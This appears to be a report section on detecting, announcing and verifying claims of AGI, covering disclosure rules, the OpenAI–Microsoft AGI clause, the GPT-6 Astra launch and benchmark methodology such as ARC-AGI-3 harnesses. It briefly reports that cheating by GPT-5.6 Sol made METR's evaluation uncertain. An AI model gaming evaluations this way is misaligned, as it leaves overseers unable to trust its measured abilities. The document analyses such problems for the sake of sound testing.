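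A listed company with AGI in its laboratory may be able to say nothing for a while. But if it tells investors that AI is years away from replacing its engineers, they could sue when they learn the truth. Executives who know about the AGI can't legally trade on that knowledge, and if they tell selected investors, the company generally has to tell everyone.

The EU's rule is stricter. A company listed there must publish information as soon as possible if it would significantly affect the company's share price. The company may wait if publishing would harm its legitimate interests, as long as the delay won't mislead the public and the information stays confidential. A leak would therefore usually force an announcement.

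These rules cover listed developers such as Alphabet, Google's parent company, but not privately owned ones. Private investors can negotiate their own rights to information. OpenAI and Microsoft have attached consequences to AGI in their contract, but a contract between companies gives the public no right to know.

### What outsiders could notice

People outside a company can look for indirect signs of AGI, but Sarma and colleagues consider these far less reliable than the company's own measurements. They think the most useful thing to track is the share of a company's AI research done by AI, which outsiders can't see directly.

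Data centres are hard to hide. Satellite images show the buildings and cooling equipment, and power connections indicate roughly how many chips they can run. But outsiders can't tell from this whether the chips are training a model, serving customers or doing secret research. A company would look more suspicious if its computing power grew much faster than its customers' use of its products, though it might be preparing for future demand.

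A hidden AGI could lower or raise a company's income. A company that kept its best model private would give up sales, so its income might look low for the amount it spent. If it used the model to run other businesses, it might report profits that its known products couldn't explain. Outsiders might also notice that the company had stopped hiring programmers and researchers but was producing more than before, though companies freeze hiring for many other reasons.

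A calculation shows how much such signs are worth. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5% chance that a company has a secret AGI, and that a hiring freeze is three times as likely if it does. After seeing a freeze, the observer should raise the chance to

(0.05 × 3) ÷ (0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 14%

Three independent signs of the same strength would raise the probability to about 59%. But the signs are rarely independent. A company short of money might both freeze hiring and limit what customers could use, even if it had no AGI.

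Unexplained results would be better evidence of an undisclosed AGI. A company might suddenly publish solutions to difficult problems in several fields, or improve its products much faster than its staff could with its known models. OpenAI said that a model had written its 722 mathematical manuscripts. A more secretive company could publish such work under its researchers' names, and outsiders would have to ask how so few people had produced so much.

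## What happens when a company announces AGI?

A company that announces AGI still has to persuade other people that it has built it. Until April 2026, OpenAI also had a contract under which Microsoft would lose valuable rights once AGI existed. OpenAI never invoked that clause. By September 2026, when its president welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", payments to Microsoft no longer depended on AGI. He offered no test that others could use to check his claim.

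### The clause in the Microsoft contract

In July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would pay for computing power by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording from that announcement onward. Under the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI could therefore take Microsoft's money without promising it the technology OpenAI most wanted to control, and Microsoft gave up rights to something that seemed remote. Even a year later, the median forecast on Metaculus put general AI about fifty years away.

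A contract like this needs a test for whether AGI exists, and the definition in OpenAI's charter doesn't provide one. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial test in 2023. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total its earliest investors were entitled to.

Profit is easier to audit than intelligence, but it doesn't measure intelligence. If three companies had equally capable AGI and competed on price, perhaps none of them would make $100 billion from it. A far less capable system might make that much by showing advertisements to a billion people. The reported wording also has no time limit. A system that earned $5 billion a year would take 20 years to reach $100 billion, and it isn't clear whether it would have passed the test in its first year.

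The companies' new agreement of October 2025 still let OpenAI declare AGI, but required an independent expert panel to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's website summary of the agreement doesn't name the panel's members or explain who would choose them or what they would test. On 27 February 2026 the companies stated jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for judging it had not changed. On 27 April they amended the agreement again. The table compares the October terms with the amendment, as OpenAI (2026) described it.

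| Subject | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of OpenAI's revenue that goes to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
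| Where other companies can buy direct access to the models | Mostly on Microsoft's cloud until AGI | On any cloud, though new products usually reach Microsoft's first |
| Expert panel | Verifies a declaration by OpenAI | Not mentioned |

The revenue payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so AGI can no longer end them. It also can't end Microsoft's exclusive rights, because Microsoft no longer has any. Willison and The Verge both took the new payment terms to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and they are probably right. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger, according to a report in The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). But the published text doesn't show that the companies abolished the definition or the panel, or that AGI could no longer end Microsoft's rights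 to research methods.

### Who would have gained from a declaration

The 2019 terms gave OpenAI a reason to claim AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI paying its investors their capped return, cutting ties with them and going back to running a superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. The profit test protected Microsoft from such a sudden exit. To end the licence, OpenAI would have had to show that its systems could earn enough to pay those investors in full, not just that they did well on exams.

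The October 2025 agreement left OpenAI with less to gain. A verified declaration would have ended the payments and let OpenAI keep its newest research methods to itself, but Microsoft would still have had a licence to the AGI. Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it would have recovered part of any loss. Suppose that OpenAI owed Microsoft $10 billion in a given year, an invented figure, and that AGI cancelled the payment. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's extra profit would be

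0.27 × $10 billion = $2.7 billion

Microsoft would still be $7.3 billion worse off, so it would have wanted the panel to say no. But it also had a reason to want a yes, because the agreement restricted how it could pursue AGI by itself. Until someone declared AGI, any models Microsoft built for that purpose with OpenAI's technology had to stay within limits on computing power. Those limits were far above what developers were then using to train leading models, so they probably mattered little to Microsoft.

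Since April 2026, Microsoft has been due the same payments whether or not OpenAI has AGI, so an AGI claim by OpenAI no longer threatens Microsoft's income. Siegler argues that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI loses nothing by using it. This goes slightly too far, since a company that claims AGI invites ridicule and perhaps regulation.

OpenAI didn't declare AGI under the old terms, even though they gave it a financial reason to. It may have doubted that it could convince a panel, or it may have valued good relations with Microsoft more than the money. Brockman spoke of an AGI era just over four months after the amendment, which might suggest that the contract had kept OpenAI quiet, but by September the company also had a much better model to talk about.

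### The promise to stop competing

In its charter, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger, according to the charter, would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI still had this promise on its website on 24 June 2026, but Altman had left it out of the new principles he published in April. The closest he comes to it in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) is to say he expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before it continues. That is a much smaller commitment than giving up the race, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided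 by the new principles. Altman promises in them to be open about when, how and why they change, but he doesn't explain this omission.

Outsiders could not easily hold OpenAI to the promise, because OpenAI would judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI. In October, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI in two to three years. That is near the charter's trigger if his company builds it, but OpenAI could reply that it was ahead. If Brockman is right that AGI already exists, no rival can get there first, so the promise has expired without OpenAI breaking it.

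### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

Days before the launch, Altman told the *Sources* podcast that AGI was "at best" a very poorly defined term and that he had been about to call it an irrelevant marketing term, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*.

Brockman used the term anyway at a press briefing on 3 September. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he mentioned the end of the contractual trigger and described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". When asked directly whether OpenAI had reached AGI, he said that for him personally, "we're there", according to *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת* on the Israeli news site ynet. Goldstuck writes in *AI is now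 superior to humans* that Brockman left readers to decide for themselves. Brockman ended the briefing by saying, "Welcome to the AGI era."

Brockman was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which was recorded before the launch and published the next day. He expected OpenAI's previous model, Astra or the next model to cross most people's threshold for AGI. Anyone using his answer to settle a forecast would have three possible dates.

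By 7 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had posted "AGI has arrived" on X. He congratulated OpenAI and gave Nvidia's hardware some of the credit, Free Press Journal reports. It was his second such claim of the year, and TechSpot pointed out his commercial interest in its headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) reports that two Australian specialists disputed the company's claims. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, offered to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Someone probably would find them, but OpenAI's charter allows for such failures, because a system could fail at a children's game and still outperform people at most paid work.

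Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to the definitions. She asked why economic value should decide what counts as general intelligence, when it leaves out care and ethical judgement. OpenAI's other phrase, "generally smarter than humans", doesn't specify which humans, at what tasks or with what tools. She concluded that, on the public evidence, Astra had not achieved AGI, because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. The lack of a stable definition is a good reason to reject Brockman's claim as unproven, but not to be sure he is wrong, because showing that Astra falls short also requires one.

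OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations makes its technology look more like AGI, but the AGI Society points out that OpenAI attributed the proposed proof to a more capable internal model and used Astra only to formalise and verify it. If AGI means a single system that can do most intellectual work, a company can't show it has AGI by adding up what several systems have done.

Hassabis evidently didn't count Astra as AGI either, since a month later he still placed AGI in the future. ARC Prize, which runs the puzzle benchmark on which Astra did so well, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

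### An opinion, a slogan or a declaration

Brockman gave a personal opinion when he said "we're there". "Welcome to the AGI era" is a slogan with no criteria for what counts as an AGI era, so nobody can show that it is false. Huang's post is an unqualified assertion, but it is about another company's product, which his own company had helped to build.

A corporate declaration of AGI would be a claim by OpenAI that a particular system met a particular definition, made for instance in its launch documents or a statement from its board. OpenAI made no such declaration when it launched Astra. Goldstuck notes that the launch page calls Astra the company's most intelligent and aligned model but doesn't call it AGI. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* likewise found no formal claim in the launch materials. When a reporter gave Brockman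 the chance to make such a claim, he talked about a spiritual concept instead.

News readers could easily have mistaken Brockman's remark for an official statement by OpenAI. The headline of Fried (2026), *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, attributes his slogan to the whole company. The difference matters to anyone who has bet on what OpenAI will announce, and to investors, who can hold a company to its official statements more easily than to an executive's personal remarks.

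OpenAI's leaders have made large claims since then without declaring AGI. On 30 November, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI published an essay on how far beyond human ability superintelligence should go. The next day, at an Amazon cloud conference, Altman predicted that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. In the remarks reported in Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance': OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026), he didn't claim that OpenAI had built AGI.

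### Earlier claims

In March 2023, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, argued more cautiously that an early version of GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early but incomplete AGI. The researchers had tested it on problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other fields. Critics objected that outsiders couldn't repeat the experiments because OpenAI had not released that version. The claim also looks generous given GPT-4's time horizon, which METR later measured at three and a half minutes. But it hardly served Microsoft's interests under the contract, since Microsoft stood to lose its licence if OpenAI achieved AGI.

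In early 2026, a group of academics argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. They reasoned that no person is an expert in everything or free of strange mistakes, so it is unfair to demand either from a machine. This is a strong answer to critics who treat every silly error as proof that a model isn't intelligent, but a weaker one to the complaint that models don't keep learning from experience. Employees make mistakes too, but after six months in a job they have usually stopped making the same ones. That April, Hassabis listed continual learning as an unsolved problem.

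Huang made his first claim in March 2026, about a much easier target. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how long it would be before an AI could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. "I think it's now," Huang replied. Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, reports that Huang then pointed out that Fridman had said a billion but had not said forever. Huang was thinking of an AI agent that makes an app or a digital influencer that is briefly a hit, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

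An AI could pass that test with one lucky product, whereas OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Huang gave no definition in September. If AGI had already arrived in March, Astra can't have marked its arrival, so he must have changed his standard or forgotten his earlier answer.

### Would a clear break settle it?

Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would agree was AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". In spring 2026 he was still predicting that text models would "go to AGI", according to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. By September he was saying that the AGI era had begun, and by the end of November he and Altman were writing about limits on superintelligence. By then they were treating AGI as a stage they were leaving, though they had never formally announced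 it.

Other people may come to accept AGI just as gradually. In a small Cybernews poll in October 2026, 22.3% of AI researchers thought AGI already existed. If that share rose by ten percentage points a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would pass half in the summer of 2029, even if nothing in particular happened that summer.

Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI's November essay suggests safety thresholds based on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of about 8. Such thresholds could make an AGI announcement less important, because companies could agree to add safeguards at a certain perplexity without agreeing on whether the model was AGI. But perplexity wouldn't show whether the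 model could do anyone's job, which is what most people want to know when they hear that AGI has arrived.

The opposite view is that people still argue about whether AGI has arrived only because AI has changed so little so far. If firms replaced most of their office staff with AI in two years, and the economy began to grow by 10% a year, few people would care whether a model could beat an eight-year-old at some puzzle. This seems right for definitions based on work, like the one in OpenAI's charter, because the work itself would be the evidence. But in Ana's forecast, that evidence would come 15 years after AGI first existed in a laboratory. Such a change in the economy could settle whether AGI had arrived, but people could still argue about which model had been the first.

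A scientific breakthrough by an AI would probably do less to settle whether AGI has arrived. Even a verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't end the argument between Musk and LeCun, because they were judging AI by different tasks.

A committee sometimes settles an argument like this. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, and most textbooks adopted it, although some astronomers still object. The expert panel in the Microsoft agreement could have ruled on AGI in a similar way, but it would have been applying a definition from a private contract, and only the two companies would have had to accept its ruling.

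## How could outsiders check the claim?

To check a claim of AGI, outsiders need a stated definition, a model that stays the same during testing, and tasks it hasn't practised. They also need human results on the same tasks, a tester who doesn't work for the company, a search for cheating, and trials on real work. The testing of GPT-6 Astra on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 met several of these conditions, but the results don't show that it is AGI.

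### What a sound check needs

The company has to state its definition before anyone runs the tests. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* points out that announcements of AGI are hard to interpret without an agreed definition, but outsiders can check a claim even if not everyone accepts the definition behind it. If a company claims that its model beats the typical professional at 90% of office tasks, people who prefer another definition can still find out whether the claim is true. A company that hasn't committed to a definition can wait for the results and then pick one its model meets. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging AGI claims, therefore favours definitions that nobody can quietly narrow after seeing how a system did.

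Testers then have to fix the model's version, its settings and how much it may spend on each task. According to Live Science, a draft that OpenAI gave to journalists listed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, but the launch page gave it as 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists both scores, for different amounts of reasoning, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the better run. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy suspected "benchmaxxing", which means repeating a test with small changes and reporting the best result.

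Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each of 50 tasks. Its score will typically be off by

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) ≈ 7 percentage points

in either direction. If the company runs the test ten times and publishes only the best score, that score will average about 71%, although the model hasn't improved at all.

A high score also means little if the model was trained on the test questions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes an example from an earlier version, in which each puzzle is a grid of numbers that stand for colours. Google's Gemini 3 named the right colours in its reasoning, though the testers had mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark, so it had probably seen many such puzzles in training. Keeping the questions secret is only a partial defence, because a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train the model on those.

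Without results from people on the same tasks, nobody can tell whether 80% is a good score. Specialists might get 95% or 40%. The choice of people matters too, since METR's staff fixed its software much faster than outside contractors did.

Outsiders need an independent tester because a company can choose which results to publish. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, was 4.2%, down from 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Live Science reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found a drop from 92% to 51%. Both tests showed an improvement, though they evidently counted different things. A customer who had read only OpenAI's figures would think the problem was nearly solved.

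Someone also has to read the records of what the model did, because automated grading can't always distinguish a solution from a trick. Cheating made METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol so uncertain.

Trials on real work come last because they are the slowest and most expensive. Artificial Analysis ranked Astra lower than it had ranked Sol on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, despite Astra's record scores on other tests. Even those tasks are short and self-contained compared with a job. A better trial would give the model and some new employees the same jobs in several firms for six months. Managers would grade the work without knowing who had done it, and record how often someone had to step in. But the model's developer would probably be selling a newer model by the time the trial ended.

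### What Astra did on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square, but isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, so facts learned from the internet should be of little use. Later levels combine what the player has learned in earlier ones.

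The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (actions in the human baseline ÷ player's actions)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets only 25% for the level, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. Later levels also count for more. Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 20 actions. A model finishes the first two in 20 actions each and the third in 40, then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

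(1 × 100% + 2 × 100% + 3 × 25%) ÷ 15 = 25%

even though it finished three of the five levels.

The human results come from 486 members of the public who tried candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two finished it. "Humans can solve 100% of the environments" therefore means that some people solved each game, though a typical person might fail several. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed a level. Because it leaves out everyone who got stuck, it is a stricter standard than the average participant's performance.

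In March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize tested Astra on 55 games it keeps private, using two harnesses and six settings for how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

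With the standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long. Memory seems to matter much more here than extra reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

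The standard harness is the right one for comparing models from different companies, because it tests them all under the same conditions. The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage, like that of many others, wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's score.

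The adapter is better for finding out what Astra can do with the software its developer built for it. It may also be fairer for comparing Astra with people, because visitors to the test centre could remember what they had just been thinking, though they had no notepad. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. On OpenAI's launch page, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, described this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

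A harness can also contain hidden human help. In one early experiment described in *ARC-AGI-3*, researchers built a harness after studying three of the games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The adapter is less open to this objection because it manages memory and contains no strategy for the games.

ARC Prize says neither score shows that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and the games cover only a narrow range of skills. Their rules and goals are fixed, whereas an employee often has to work out what is worth doing while other people keep changing the situation. Passing ARC-AGI-3 removes only one objection to calling Astra AGI, although failing it would have been good evidence that Astra wasn't. Toby Walsh told Information Age that there will probably never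 be a single test for AGI because of the "general" in its name.

Outsiders can also check the cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more if they solved it, so Astra cost about 19 times as much as a successful person. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI allows only five times. Puzzle games aren't a job, and prices may fall quickly, but an AGI claim that omits the cost is missing important information.

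### Scoring how general a system is

Since one test can't cover everything, some researchers have proposed grading a system on many abilities. "Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates how well a system performs from the range of tasks it can handle. A chess program can be superhuman at a single game, while a chatbot can handle many kinds of tasks but do them only moderately well.

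| Level | Performance compared with skilled adults |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Systems are compared with people who have the skill in question, so a translation system is compared with translators. In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as a level 1 general system and thought no general system had reached level 2. The scheme makes claims easier to compare, since "AGI" alone could mean anything from level 1 upwards. But it has no fixed set of tasks, so two testers who agree on what every level means could test the same model on different tasks and give it different grades.

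*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) specifies the tasks. It defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists use to design intelligence tests. The test divides intelligence into ten abilities worth 10 points each, for a total of 100.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
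|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Each ability's points are divided among smaller parts. Reasoning, for example, has two points for deduction, four for finding a rule from examples, two for understanding what other people know, and one each for planning and adapting to feedback. GPT-5 lost two points on finding rules and one on adapting. Human graders use the best tests available to decide whether a model can do each kind of task, so different graders may give different scores.

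GPT-5's most revealing score is its zero for long-term memory. Someone who tells it about a project on Monday can't rely on it to remember on Tuesday. Developers compensate by giving the model a long record to reread, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this takes a lot of computing power and fails when a job requires weeks of accumulated experience. They call such workarounds "contortions" that make a system look more general than it is.

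Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the points because strength in mathematics can then hide a complete lack of memory. He prefers averages that give more weight to low scores. One is the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product. Scores of 50 and 50 give 50, but 90 and 10 give 30, although both pairs have an ordinary average of 50. By combining a range of such averages, Fourati gets 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

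He is right that an office worker who forgot everything overnight couldn't make up for it by being good at algebra. But his result depends heavily on which tiny positive number he substitutes for zeros, which would otherwise make the geometric mean zero. For GPT-5's scores, replacing the zero with 0.0001% gives a geometric mean of 15%, and replacing it with 1% gives 39%, although no memory test could distinguish 0.0001% from 1%.

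The weights are also a choice. Counting long-term memory three times would lower GPT-5's total to 48%, while counting knowledge, language and mathematics twice would raise it to 66%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the scheme for using a list of abilities that psychologists drew up before the debate over AGI began, but says the scheme's designers should disclose how they chose the weights and tests. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the scheme excludes six physical or sensory domains of human ability, including touch and smell.

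Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total score can mislead and recommend publishing all ten scores, which seems the best use of the scheme. The two published profiles are of models now well behind the frontier, so they can't settle whether Astra is AGI, but they suggest which abilities to test. A tester could start by teaching Astra a new task on Monday and checking on Friday whether it could still do it.

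### Astra against the older tests

In September 2026, a week after Astra's launch, the AGI Society compared the public evidence about the model with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It noted that no test of AGI is generally accepted. The tests included Alan Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain. They also included AI researcher Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which machines must be able to do the jobs people are paid for, and the coffee test, in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

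For some of these tests, including the imitation game, the AGI Society found evidence about earlier GPT models but none about Astra. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes a 2025 experiment in which people chatted for five minutes with another person and with GPT-4.5, then guessed which was human. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time. Astra is unlikely to do worse, but a newer model isn't guaranteed to be better at everything, and a five-minute test is much easier to pass than the two-hour one Metaculus requires.

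The list also includes ten tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage. Marcus and Brundage would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality, but Marcus thinks Astra may manage only one or two. On tests of practical work, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business tasks that involve several applications. The second score in particular is hard to reconcile with the idea that Astra can already do most office work unaided.

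The comparison is useful mainly for showing which experiments have yet to be done. The older tests are based on different definitions of AGI, so the number Astra has passed wouldn't be a meaningful score. A robot that can make coffee, for example, may be useless at law.

### What mathematics shows about checking

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. That earned 35 of 42 points, just enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad's own graders marked Google's answers, and Demis Hassabis said Google had waited to announce its result because the organisers wanted independent experts to verify results first. OpenAI asked three former medallists to mark its answers and announced its result two days before Google. OpenAI said it had waited until after the closing ceremony,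 as an organiser had requested.

Both companies published their proofs, so anyone who knew enough mathematics could check them, regardless of the dispute over timing. But marking the proofs couldn't show how the models had produced them. The Olympiad's president said the organisers could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped.

OpenAI's 722 manuscripts of October 2026 raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anyone can run the small, well-tested program that does the checking, so a mathematician doesn't have to trust OpenAI or the model that wrote the proof. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Specialists have to read those results, which can take months for a difficult paper.

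Even a proof that Lean accepts needs some human review, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement as written, not whether the statement matches what mathematicians meant. In Lean's standard library, for example, dividing a number by zero gives zero, so a carelessly written theorem may be true only because of that convention. Reviewers have to read the statement and its definitions, but these are usually far shorter than the proof.

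A correct proof establishes a mathematical claim, but to judge how capable the model is, testers would also need to know how many attempts it made. If it produced 722 good papers from 1,000 attempts, it succeeded 72% of the time. If it needed a million attempts, it succeeded less than 0.1% of the time, and someone or something had to find the good papers among the rest. Testers would also need to know who chose the problems. Few other professions have anything like Lean, so nobody can run a program overnight to find out, for example, whether a company's new strategy was wise.

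### Who could do the checking

No public body has the job of certifying AGI, and OpenAI's contract with Microsoft no longer appears to rely on its expert panel. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments and philanthropists pay for continuous testing outside the AI companies, with secret questions that testers replace regularly. They name METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the organisations that already do part of this work.

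The two government bodies have tested models before release under voluntary agreements with companies. They concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so judging whether a model can do most people's jobs would be a new task for them. METR's work on time horizons is closer to that question, but METR is a small non-profit and can't test every kind of work. The findings of all three would depend on the access they get.

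| Access | What testers could find out | What they might still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | What customers can do with it | A better model inside the company |
| The model before release, without its safeguards | Abilities that the public version refuses to use | Whether it practised on the test |
| Full records of its reasoning and actions | Many kinds of cheating | How much people helped to prepare it |
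| Training records, internal results and staff | Leaked questions, and how much of the company's own work AI does | Whatever the company leaves out |

In September 2026, Dario Amodei announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could check an AGI claim far better than someone with a subscription, because they might see failed runs as well as successful ones and watch the model work for months.

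Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Neither the accord nor Illinois's audit requirement obliges auditors to judge whether a model is AGI.

When METR investigated Anthropic, deeper access let it study how quickly the company's research was speeding up, which outsiders could otherwise only guess at. But Anthropic removed key evidence from the published report, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

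An evaluator may be less independent if the company chooses it and can end its access. A similar concern arises in financial auditing. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services, and it approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. Embedded evaluators would be more convincing if someone else chose and paid them, if the company couldn't remove them early, and if they could publish their conclusions without its approval.

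Secrecy is harder to deal with because both sides have good reasons for it. A company can't give every tester its model's weights without risking theft, and testers can't give the company their questions without spoiling the test. ARC Prize compromises by testing models like Astra over the internet. Its questions pass through the developer's computers, and *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges a small risk that they will leak. ARC Prize keeps another 55 games for a competition whose entrants must hand over their programs, which the leading companies are unlikely to do with their best models. For an AGI claim, a company and its testers could instead use a secure site that neither controls, and let a second team repeat the tests there before anyone published a verdict.
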